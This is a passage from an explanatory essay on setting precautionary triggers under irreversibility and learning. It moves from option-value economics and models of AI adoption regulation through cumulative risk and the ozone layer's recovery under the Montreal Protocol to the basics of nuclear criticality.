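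Without learning, the authorities should preserve the forest only if the chance p of a high value is above 50 percent. With learning, waiting is worth 40 + 60p, which exceeds 50 once p passes about 17 percent, so the trigger is much lower. On the bell curve used to set the fisheries margin, this drop raises z from zero to about 1.

In the forest example, acting causes the permanent loss, but most safety triggers guard against losses caused by failing to act. Fisher and Hanemann (1986) extend the argument to these losses in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*. If an authority limits discharges into a lake and later learns that the lake was in no danger, it can lift the limits. If it does nothing and the lake is irreversibly damaged, later limits will not help. The prospect of learning therefore favours early protection, provided that the authority can relax it later.

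Fisher and Hanemann treat permanent damage as the extreme case of slow recovery. When a town stops discharging nutrients into a lake, the algae remain for a while because they have absorbed the nutrients and recycle them. Lake trout take even longer to recover, and may never recover if a less desirable species has replaced them. Fisher and Hanemann suggest studying changes low in the food chain as an early indicator for the fish that people care about, which would in effect give managers an earlier trigger. They also note that if a lake is already beyond recovery, the best course may be to do nothing.

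### When waiting has no extra value

Waiting has no option value if nobody learns anything in the meantime. If the answer might not arrive in time, waiting in the forest example is worth $40 million plus $18 million times the chance that it does. Waiting beats logging only if that chance is above 56 percent. A delay without a credible plan to learn something may therefore cost more than it is worth.

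The information must also be able to change the decision. If the wilderness could be worth at most $35 million, the authorities would log it in the second period whatever they learned, so the option value would be zero however uncertain they were.

The argument is less reliable when people can choose how much to develop. The 1974 papers assumed either an all-or-nothing choice or benefits that rise in proportion to the amount developed. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein showed that without those assumptions, the prospect of learning more later can raise or lower the best initial amount.

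In Epstein's clearest example, someone decides how much to save this year and will learn, before next year's decision, what return later savings will earn. Saving more keeps more options open, because money already spent is gone. Expecting to learn leads a person who cares mainly about total lifetime consumption to save more, but a person who strongly prefers steady consumption may save less. Better information improves that person's prospects for later years, so they spend more now to even out their consumption.

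Narain, Hanemann and Fisher defend the original result in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002). They argue that conditions other economists had called necessary for the result are only sufficient, so it can hold without them. They accept two real exceptions, the saving example and one with an oddly shaped benefit function, but consider both somewhat special. Their simulations suggest that the saving exception comes from the wish for steady consumption rather than from risk aversion. This supports Charles Kolstad's 1996 argument that the irreversibility effect is separate from risk aversion.

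Part of the defence depends on a new definition of flexibility, which Narain and colleagues measure by the range of output a firm can still reach. Epstein had also described a firm that must buy its machines before it knows the price of its product, and can adjust only its workforce afterwards. The prospect of learning the price sometimes leads such a firm to buy more machines and sometimes fewer, which Epstein counted as a failure of the effect. Under the new definition the effect holds in both cases, because a small stock of machines leaves the wider range of output if workers can easily replace machines, and a large stock does if they can't.

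The original result seems a reasonable guide for most of the cases here, since planners usually add up benefits over time. A fishing village may be closer to Epstein's exception, because its families need an income every year and a good catch in ten years does little to help them through a bad one now.

### Protective spending that is itself permanent

Sunstein's pollution controls are one example of protective spending that nobody can recover. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives the broader example of equipment that its owners can't readily convert to another use. Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) makes the general point that firms can't recover most of what they invest, but can often delay investing until they know more. Fisher shows that the resulting value of waiting is formally the same as the option value of leaving a forest untouched.

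Both acting now and waiting therefore have option value when the protection is expensive and has no resale value. Fisher and Hanemann calculate how much future information would be worth if the authority acts now and if it does not. The case for immediate action is stronger if the information would be worth more after acting, and weaker if it would be worth less.

Climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility, because greenhouse gases stay in the air and companies can't recover what they spend on cleaner equipment. Kolstad considered the two together in 1996. Alistair and David Ulph found in 1997 that the prospect of learning more later does not always justify deeper early cuts in emissions.

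Making the first protective step temporary can justify acting at a lower probability of harm. Suppose a discharge may be poisoning a lake, and if it is, a single unprotected period will cause $80 million of permanent damage. A treatment plant costs $20 million and has no other use. If the authority can only build now or do nothing, it should build once the chance of poisoning, p, exceeds 25 percent. But suppose it can also hire mobile equipment for one period at $8 million, find out whether the discharge is harmful, and build the plant only if it is. The expected cost of hiring is 8 + 20p million dollars, compared with 80p million for doing nothing, so hiring is worthwhile once the chance exceeds about 13 percent. The authority should build at once only if the chance exceeds 60 percent.

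The harm is equally permanent in both cases, but the trigger for a temporary response is set at roughly half the probability of the trigger for a permanent one. An early trigger is easier to justify if people can later stop the response.

### Acemoglu and Lensman: learning by waiting

Economists who have applied this reasoning to AI give different advice depending on how people find out about harm. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Some of the sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back, and the more capable the technology has become, the more damage it does to them.

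In this model, people learn about the danger only as time passes, and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster happens after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. By their formula, the chance of a disaster still to come falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and 3 percent after 40.

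The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises the growth rate from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8 percent. Adoption is slower in the second case because faster growth makes the damage grow faster too. It also makes future output count for more, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of the total. When potential damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth instead justifies more adoption.

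These long delays depend heavily on the assumed speed of learning. If a disaster would take two years on average to arrive, instead of 20, the same formula implies that full adoption in the slower-growth case would come sooner, after about 12 years. The example therefore supports gradual adoption more strongly than any particular timetable. Acemoglu and Lensman say that their parameter values are hugely uncertain.

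In the model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes can correct this, ideally with a separate rate for each sector. If that is impractical, the government can help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster has fallen far enough.

### Gans: learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption. In this model, people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. The model has two periods. In each period, full adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, damage d. The chance that AI is harmful is μ, and the weight given to the second period is δ. The examples below use b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9.

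Adoption is reversible if people can stop using AI in the second period. They can't undo the damage from the first. If everyone adopts AI at once, the first period is worth b − μd on average. By its end they know whether AI is harmful. If it is harmless, they carry on and gain another b. Otherwise they stop and gain nothing. Expected welfare is therefore:

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

This is positive as long as μ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb), which is 1.9 / 3.9, or 49 percent. Gans's January 2024 draft prints the denominator as d − δb, which would give 90 percent. That must be a sign error, because at 90 percent the draft's welfare expression gives 1 − 2.7 + 0.09, a loss of 1.61.

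When adoption is irreversible, whatever share people adopt in the first period stays in use in the second. Call that share x. If no harm appears, they adopt AI fully in the second period. Expected welfare is:

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The first term is the expected value of adopting x now and everything later. The second is the gain from learning. If AI is harmful, there is a chance x of discovering this in time to hold back the remaining 1 − x. The gain is zero if nobody adopts, because nobody learns, and zero under full adoption, because nothing remains to hold back.

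Full adoption is best only if the last unit still adds to welfare. At x = 1, that unit adds b − μd in the first period and reduces the gain from learning by δμ(d − b). The net effect is positive if μ is below b / ((1 + δ)d − δb), which is 1 / 4.8, or about 21 percent.

The table compares these results with two simpler cases. In one, nobody learns anything between the periods. In the other, any harm is certain to become apparent through the passage of time alone before the second period, which is a more extreme version of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption.

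| How people discover harm | Can they stop using AI? | Adopt fully at first if the chance of harm is below | Adopt at least partly at first if it is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Either | 33% | 33% |
| By using AI | Yes | 49% | 49% |
| By using AI | No | 21% | About 37% |
| By waiting | Yes | 33% | 33% |
| By waiting | No | 21% | 21% |

The 33 percent threshold comes from the ordinary cost rule, since a false alarm forgoes a benefit of 1 and a miss brings a net loss of 2. Irreversibility lowers the threshold for full adoption to 21 percent, whether people learn by waiting or only by using AI. Above 21 percent, the advice depends on how they learn. With a 30 percent chance of harm, people who learn by waiting should not adopt AI at all in the first period, while people who learn only by using it should adopt it at about 59 percent of the full level.

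A two-period model understates the effect of permanence. If the second period becomes an endless series of periods, each with 0.9 times the weight of the one before, the later periods together count nine times as much as the first. The reversible threshold then rises to 83 percent, because people can use what they learn for longer. The threshold for full irreversible adoption falls to about 5 percent, because a mistake also lasts longer.

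*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025), the journal version, reaches the same main conclusion as the draft: learning by use generally favours faster adoption, and the case for it is stronger if people can reverse the adoption.

### Which kind of learning applies

Gans argues that laboratory testing works when a process behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the world, as with many drugs and building materials. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless at first and change behaviour only after wide release. Testing before release is better suited to harms that lie in the system itself, such as a capability that one user could exploit to hurt many others.

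Learning by use also requires that people can survive the harm it causes. If damage in Gans's model is 100 times the benefit instead of three times, the two-period thresholds fall to 1.9 percent for reversible adoption and 0.5 percent for irreversible adoption. Being able to stop afterwards helps much less when most of the damage occurs in the first period.

A limited trial can often provide the information at lower risk. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first decide whether a system can go straight to release or needs a controlled trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

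Lessons from a trial also have to be useful afterwards. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, distinguishes learning that carries over to other systems from learning tied to one fragile design. A company gains more from a pilot if it builds tests it can reuse with another AI model. Companies lose more by waiting or piloting when they face competition, since a rival may enter the market first.

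Real technologies usually involve both kinds of learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine them in a model where a company can expand a technology but never shrink it. Some side effects appear only after enough time has passed, whatever the scale of use. The regulator knows less than the company, and the company may care too little about the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps expansion in each period and which the regulator resets as information arrives. The company may expand more slowly than the cap allows, and may have good reason to if it expects bad news.

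Koh and Sanguanmoo think that the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. This is some evidence for learning by use, but it can't show whether the risk was worth taking, because people who accept a 21 percent chance of harm will escape it about four times in five.

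Adoption can also become irreversible while people are still learning from it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models workers who copy their more successful peers and lose skill when they rely on AI. A period of low prices can lead them to start using AI, and they may keep using it after prices return to their old level because they can no longer do the work as well themselves. If this happens in practice, a planner who starts with Gans's 49 percent threshold may discover too late that 21 percent was the right one. Regulators who plan to learn from AI's use should therefore also monitor whether people could still stop using it.

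### Small risks that accumulate

So far the permanent choice has come up once. Many risks come up repeatedly, and a chance that seems small each time can become large in total. If each of n independent episodes has a chance p of causing permanent harm, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each episode carries a 1 percent chance of permanent harm, the chance that the harm has happened by the end of 30 episodes is 26 percent. That chance can only rise over time because the harm can't be undone. A fish stock that crosses its limit and recovers, by contrast, can enter the next episode in much the same condition as before.

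Managers who want to keep the total risk at 1 percent over 30 episodes can allow only about 0.034 percent in each one. That raises z from 2.33 to about 3.4. For the fish stock with a limit of 100,000 tonnes and a σ of 0.2, the trigger would move from 159,000 to about 197,000 tonnes.

The formula assumes that the risk in each episode is independent of the others. If the uncertainty is instead about one fixed fact, such as whether a technology is dangerous, each episode without a disaster is evidence of safety. Acemoglu and Lensman's example also begins with a risk of about 1 percent a year, because there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous and a dangerous one has a 5 percent chance of causing disaster each year. The total risk over 30 years is about 16 percent, compared with 26 percent if each year's risk were independent, and it can never exceed 20 percent. The risks from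 a series of new AI models, each with unfamiliar properties, are probably closer to independent.

Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in separating two sources of danger in AI development. State hazard comes from having a model of a given ability in use, so it grows every month. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model and depends on how far developers advance. A pause stops step hazard but not state hazard. Slower development can increase the total risk because people are exposed to each level for longer, unless they use the time to make the models safer.

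Risk accumulates in the same way under proposed limits on AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a cap of, for example, 1 percent existential risk per company per month. A company that stayed at the cap for 30 months would accumulate a 26 percent risk. For three such companies, the combined risk would be about 60 percent if their risks were independent. A monthly cap therefore needs either an end date or a limit on total risk.

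### Why a permanent loss is not an infinite one

People call some losses infinite because they are so grave. If a miss has an infinite cost, the cost rule lowers the acceptable probability to zero, and z has no upper limit. Managers would then need an infinite margin, so they would have to start protecting a fish stock no matter how large it was.

Treating a loss as infinite gives no guidance when every option carries some risk of that loss. An option with a 50 percent chance of an infinite loss has the same infinite expected loss as one with a one-in-a-billion chance, so a rule against infinite expected losses would prohibit both. It would also prohibit waiting if waiting carried any such risk. It would prohibit even an AI pause, because models already in use still pose some state hazard.

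Choosing the option with the lowest probability of an infinite loss would rank the options, but any reduction in that probability, however tiny, would then justify any finite sacrifice. A society following this rule would give up all its fishing to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of such a loss. It would also have to trust estimates of very small probabilities far more than their track record warrants.

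Acemoglu and Lensman keep the values in their model finite by assuming that people discount the future faster than the new technology grows. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the stakes become almost infinite and the best level of adoption falls to zero at every date. This result would support a ban only if waiting is safe, as it is in the model, where a disaster harms only the sectors that use the new technology. If the old technology carried a similar risk of permanent and growing damage, both choices would involve almost infinite losses, and the best choice would depend on their relative size.

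A very large finite loss doesn't cause these problems. Even if a miss were a million times as bad as a false alarm, z would be about 4.75 and the trigger for the example stock would be about 259,000 tonnes. That figure is only a rough guide, since few surveys can support a claim about one-in-a-million errors, but managers could still discuss the margin and compare it with its cost.

People who feel that no sum of money could make up for a loss can instead cap its total probability and choose the cheapest option that stays below the cap. Li Gan studies such a cap on monthly AI risk, together with a one-year limit on delay. In an illustrative scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Devoting all computing power to safety research first, then developing the models while continuing that research, cuts the chance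 to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. Regulators can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. Otherwise, they will have to accept either more risk or a longer delay.

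## Ozone: harm that continues long after the cause is cut

When managers close a fishery, boats stop killing fish almost at once. The ozone layer responds far more slowly when manufacturers stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damage it most. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and eye disease. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam for decades before anyone suspected a problem. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, but scientists expect ozone over Antarctica to take until the 2060s to recover.

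### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough for air currents to carry them into the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 kilometres up. Ultraviolet radiation breaks them apart there and frees their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to another loose oxygen atom and is free to start again:

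Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules in this way before it ends up in a less reactive compound.

The loss is much faster over Antarctica. A ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere, according to NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency. Reactions on the cloud particles return chlorine to its destructive forms, and a large share of the ozone overhead disappears each spring, creating the ozone hole.

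### A stock that drains slowly

CFCs build up in the air because nature removes only a small fraction of them each year. If emissions stop, the share remaining after t years is:

share remaining = exp(−t / lifetime)

A gas's atmospheric lifetime is the time it takes for the stock to fall to about 37 percent of its starting level once emissions stop. In *Lifetimes of Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Substances, Their Replacements, and Related Species*, Ko, Newman and colleagues (2013) recommend lifetimes of 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12, the two best-known CFCs. Fifty years after the last emission, 38 percent of the CFC-11 and 61 percent of the CFC-12 would still be in the air.

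Nobody can directly observe how long a gas lasts in the atmosphere, so Ko and colleagues combined estimates of its lifetime from atmospheric models with others based on measurements. Their most likely range is 43 to 67 years for CFC-11 and 88 to 122 years for CFC-12. With those lifetimes, 31 to 47 percent of the CFC-11 and 57 to 66 percent of the CFC-12 would remain after 50 years. An earlier official lifetime of 45 years for CFC-11 would have given 33 percent.

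With lifetimes this long, a large cut in emissions may not stop the stock from growing. If emissions of CFC-12 have been rising by 3 percent a year for a long time, the atmosphere removes only about a quarter as much each year as industry emits. If governments then halve emissions and hold them there, industry at first still emits twice as much as the atmosphere removes, and the stock keeps growing until it has roughly doubled. Stopping the growth at once would take a cut of about 75 percent, or about 61 percent for CFC-11, which breaks down sooner.

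Emissions also continue after production ends, because old foam and equipment leak CFCs. Scientists call the CFCs still inside these products the bank. CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of 52 years, so without emissions the amount in the air would fall by 1.9 percent a year. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by only 0.8 percent a year, so emissions, mostly from the bank, were replacing more than half of what the atmosphere removed.

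### What scientists knew when governments acted

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone. They based this on laboratory chemistry and a calculation, but nobody had observed any loss. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway still restricted CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which recognised the need to protect the ozone layer and set up cooperation on research, but limited no chemicals.

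Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe springtime loss of ozone above their station at Halley Bay. Researchers had expected gradual thinning over many decades. Their models had left out the reactions on cloud particles, so nobody had predicted a hole.

When governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had good evidence that chlorine destroys ozone, that CFCs were accumulating, and that a hole opened over Antarctica each spring. They had not settled what caused the hole. Some suspected changes in the winds or in the sun's activity, and aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements that month. Scientists were also unsure whether ozone was declining over the rest of the world. The International Ozone Trends Panel's report, which did much to answer both questions, came out in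 1988, a year after the treaty, according to the chronology in NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022).

The treaty's preamble, which the Attorney General's Chambers' *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (2023) reproduces as later amended, reflects this history. It notes the "precautionary measures" that some countries had already taken and calls ozone depletion a "scientifically established problem", a phrase that governments added in 1990, once the evidence was available.

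### Production limits, assessments and adjustments

The Montreal Protocol has no numerical trigger that requires countries to stop producing ozone-depleting chemicals when ozone falls to a particular level. Scientists define the ozone hole as the area with less than 220 Dobson units of ozone, as Kovac (2026) notes in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*. (A hundred Dobson units would make a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at the ground.) But nobody is obliged to act when ozone falls below that threshold.

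The treaty instead limits how much of each substance countries may produce and consume, on a fixed timetable. The original version froze CFCs at their 1986 level, then cut them in steps to half that level by the late 1990s. Under the text on the Dutch legal site Lawreader, the 50 percent cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, voted otherwise after considering the scientific assessments, so countries that doubted the danger had to win that vote to stop the cut.

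Halving was still too little to stop CFC-12 from building up, if the steady-growth example is even roughly right. The treaty provided for corrections. Article 6 requires the parties to reassess the controls at least every four years from 1990, with the help of expert panels. Article 2(9) then lets them make "adjustments". According to the copy published by METI, Japan's trade ministry, an adjustment can change the scope, amount and timing of the cuts, or the official figure for how strongly a substance depletes ozone.

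The UN's Ozone Secretariat says parties must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. They may vote only as a last resort, after seeking consensus. Passing an adjustment now takes two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries that the treaty treats separately and a majority of the rest. An older version of the rules, also published by the Secretariat, required the two-thirds to represent half of total consumption. Under both versions, the decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice.

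Most environmental treaties can be tightened only by an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Montreal Protocol needs amendments to add new substances, but its parties can cut listed ones faster through adjustments, which bind every party. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000. They based the decision "on the basis of assessments" under Article 6, according to the text in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), and the change took effect about eight months later. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they brought the date forward to 1996. These adjustments were also binding on all parties, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, and took effect in September 1993. Developing countries had until 2010. The parties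 used the adjustment procedure six times between 1990 and 2007.

### The modelled world without the protocol

*What would have happened to the ozone layer ...?* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulates an atmosphere in which production of ozone-depleting substances grows by 3 percent a year indefinitely. Compared with 1980, 17 percent of the ozone is gone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. Severe polar losses last all year instead of only in spring. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn have more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

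Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stays constant until about 2053 and is almost gone by 2058. It collapses because stronger upward air currents cool the region until the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole can start there too. A trigger based only on measurements of this layer would have given no warning for decades, and then about five years' warning. Most of the CFC-12 emitted in those decades would still have been in the air.

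This result comes from one model of an extreme case, in which CFC production grows 3 percent a year and so doubles about every 23 years. Governments would probably not have allowed that growth to continue while sunburn rates soared, so the result is better read as an estimate of what CFCs could do than as a forecast. Without the protocol, governments might well have acted in, say, 2010, and people would then have lived with the consequences for the rest of the century.

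### How long recovery takes

The protocol's effects have moved through the atmosphere in stages. The dates below come mostly from NOAA's 2022 assessment.

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Governments agree production limits | 1987 |
| Emissions begin to fall strongly | Late 1980s |
| Chlorine entering the stratosphere peaks | 1993 |
| Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peak | About 2000 |
| A scientific assessment first reports signs of ozone recovery | 2014 |
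| Ozone returns to its 1980 level, near-global average | About 2040 |
| The same, Arctic | About 2045 |
| The same, Antarctic | About 2066 |

By 2020, the chlorine entering the stratosphere had fallen by only 11.5 percent from its peak. Over Antarctica, ozone-depleting substances have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

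These recovery dates may change soon. The executive summary of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year. In November 2026 NOAA and NASA scientists still considered the layer on track to recover later this century, but other researchers have found reasons to expect delay. The protocol exempts substances used as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals) because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that more than that escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock emissions and space debris together could postpone recovery by up to a decade. The 2022 assessment estimated that eliminating feedstock emissions would allow chlorine levels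 in the mid-latitudes to recover almost four years sooner.

Even when ozone returns to its 1980 level, the atmosphere will not be the same as it was in 1980. Carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which raises ozone there, so part of the recovery will come from another form of pollution. Ozone in the lower stratosphere outside the polar regions has so far shown no sign of recovering, although models predict a small increase.

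### Why a trigger on ozone loss would come too late

Suppose governments in 1980 had wanted to keep worldwide ozone loss below 5 percent, and had agreed to ban CFCs once the measured loss reached some trigger. In Newman and colleagues' simulation, the loss grows by an average of about 0.4 percentage points a year up to 2020. If it kept growing at that rate for 15 years after a ban, while foam leaked CFCs and chlorine rose through the atmosphere, ozone would fall by another 6 percentage points, so even a trigger set at the first sign of loss would have been too late. The 6-point estimate is probably too high, because the loss would slow before it stopped, but it also leaves out measurement error, which is large.

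Most of that error comes from the weather, so the hole's size is a poor guide to how much chlorine is in the air. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). A year later an unusually strong polar vortex produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres, although the amount of chlorine had barely changed. NASA's Paul Newman estimated that the 2026 hole would have been roughly 10 to 20 percent larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. A rule based on a single year's hole would have indicated that the ozone layer was safe in 2025 and in danger in 2026.

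Averaging measurements over many years reduces the noise but delays detection of a trend. Between 1996 and 2020, ozone outside the polar regions rose by about 0.3 percent per decade, with an uncertainty at least as large. After 25 years of measurements, scientists still have low confidence that they have detected a recovery there.

While the stock is growing, each year spent waiting for clearer evidence delays recovery by more than a year. If the amount of CFC-12 in the air is increasing by 3 percent a year, one more year of growth adds about three years to the time it takes to fall back to a given level. Including the year of waiting, the air returns to that level about four years later. For CFC-11, the delay is about two and a half years.

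The rule therefore has to apply to something that changes early. Governments could measure ozone, chlorine in the stratosphere, CFCs in the air near the ground, or production, and each is further from the harm than the one before. Every step away from the harm adds some error, as Koessler and colleagues point out about AI thresholds. A tonne of CFC-11 in a refrigerator does no damage until it leaks, and limits on production may forbid some harmless uses. But production is the only one of the four that a government can stop within months. When a harm lags its cause by decades, a less accurate measure is worth accepting if people can still act on it.

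Short-lived chemicals don't need such early action. Dichloromethane, an industrial solvent that the protocol does not control, lasts less than about six months in the air. Its emissions are growing and reduce average ozone by about 1 Dobson unit. According to the 2022 assessment, eliminating them should quickly reverse the loss. Governments may have good reasons to control dichloromethane now, but waiting ten years would not affect ozone for the next century, as the same delay with CFC-12 would.

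### The unreported CFC-11

A limit on production works only if somebody can detect hidden production. Every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 by 2010, and emissions should then have fallen steadily as the bank of CFC-11 in existing products emptied. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) describes how scientists discovered that emissions had not fallen steadily.

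Two global networks measure CFC-11 at remote sites. Its concentration fell by 0.8 percent a year in 2002–2012 but by only 0.5 percent a year in 2014–2018. Over the same years the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew, which pointed to a source in the north. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions in 2014–2016 had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than in 2002–2012. Old products could not plausibly account for the rise, so someone had to be making new CFC-11.

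Stations downwind of eastern China then helped to locate the source. Researchers measured the gas in passing pollution plumes and estimated that the region's emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year. That would explain about 60 percent of the global increase, give or take 40 percentage points. The gas was most likely used in insulating foam. In 2019, the year after publication, global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26 percent, and eastern China again accounted for about 60 percent of the drop.

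The extra emissions totalled between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes. Chipperfield and colleagues expect them to delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by six months to three years, and possibly longer if much of the new CFC-11 is still trapped in foam. The damage is modest because the emissions ended quickly once they were public. It had taken about five years to notice them, partly because a few thousand extra tonnes a year make little difference to a stock of several million.

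Scientists detected the unexpected emissions because they happened to be watching closely enough, not because a preset trigger forced anyone to investigate. Only a few regions have stations that can trace emissions to their source. NOAA's 2022 assessment could not rule out that some of the unexpected emissions were continuing. In November 2026 the parties discussed new monitoring stations but could not agree on how to run them, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

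HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that the protocol also covers, most clearly shows why independent measurements are needed. Measurements of the air put its 2019 emissions at 17,200 tonnes, compared with 2,200 tonnes in estimates based on what countries report. The parties were still discussing the discrepancy at the same meeting in 2026.

### What made ozone an easier case

Applying the rule to production was practical because a fairly small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs in large plants. Governments knew whom to regulate and could count the output, so they did not have to police the millions of people who owned refrigerators and spray cans. Control at the source would be much harder if users could make more of the substance themselves, as anyone with a copy of an AI model's weights can make more copies.

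Industry also had substitutes, or could develop them at a tolerable cost. A false alarm would therefore have cost little, which under the cost rule justifies acting on weak evidence. The first replacements, HCFCs, still damaged ozone somewhat, so the parties later scheduled their removal too. The next, HFCs, hardly affect ozone but include powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to reduce them, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. If CFCs had been as hard to replace as coal or oil were in the 1980s, governments might not have acted on the same evidence in 1987.

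The ozone layer also repairs itself. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone from ordinary oxygen, so ozone returns as the chlorine declines. Governments could therefore start with a cut that was too small and correct it in 1990 and 1992, though this meant a longer wait for recovery and more skin cancer in the meantime. The Ozone Secretariat puts the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5 percent, and for most of the remaining damage, the only option is to wait.

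## Nuclear criticality: margins fixed before work begins

Governments had years to respond to ozone loss, but someone standing beside a tank of uranium solution may have less than a second between the first sign of trouble and a fatal dose of radiation. Plants that process uranium or plutonium therefore set their safety margins in advance, by experiment and calculation, and try to design the work so that nobody's life depends on reacting quickly.

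### The chain reaction and k-effective

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases 2.43 neutrons on average. Some escape through the surface of the material, some are absorbed by nuclei that don't split, and the rest split more nuclei. Engineers track k-effective, or k, which is the size of one generation of neutrons divided by the size of the one before. If k is 0.9, a thousand neutrons lead to 900, then 810, and the reaction dies out. If k is 1, the reaction sustains itself, and engineers call the material critical. If k is above 1, the reaction grows. For a plant that only handles the material, the limit is therefore a k of 1.

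The value of k depends on more than the amount of uranium or plutonium. Neutrons escape more easily from a thin slab or a narrow cylinder than from a sphere. Water slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split a nucleus, and water around a vessel reflects some of the escaping neutrons back in. McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000), in *A Review of Criticality Accidents*, estimate that the plutonium solution in a 1958 accident would have been critical as a sphere containing 0.84 kg of plutonium. They estimate about 9 kg for the plutonium metal in a 1978 accident.

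### Delayed neutrons and response time

Most of the new neutrons, called prompt neutrons, appear at once, but about 0.7 percent emerge later, as the fragments of split nuclei decay. Training material from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, gives half-lives between 0.23 and 55.7 seconds for the fragments that emit these delayed neutrons. Reactor operators depend on this delay. At a k of 1.005, the prompt neutrons alone replace only 1.005 × 0.993, or 99.8 percent, of each generation, so the reaction can grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrive. Above a k of about 1.007, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, a state called prompt critical.

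*CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a course on Canadian reactors, gives the average time between generations as 0.085 seconds with delayed neutrons and 0.001 seconds without them. If each generation is 0.05 percent larger than the last, power rises in one second by about 0.6 percent with delayed neutrons and 65 percent without them. In the IAEA's example, each generation is 1.2 percent larger than the last (k = 1.012) and lasts 60 millionths of a second. Power would rise sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and, if nothing stopped it, by a factor of nearly 500 million in a tenth of a second.

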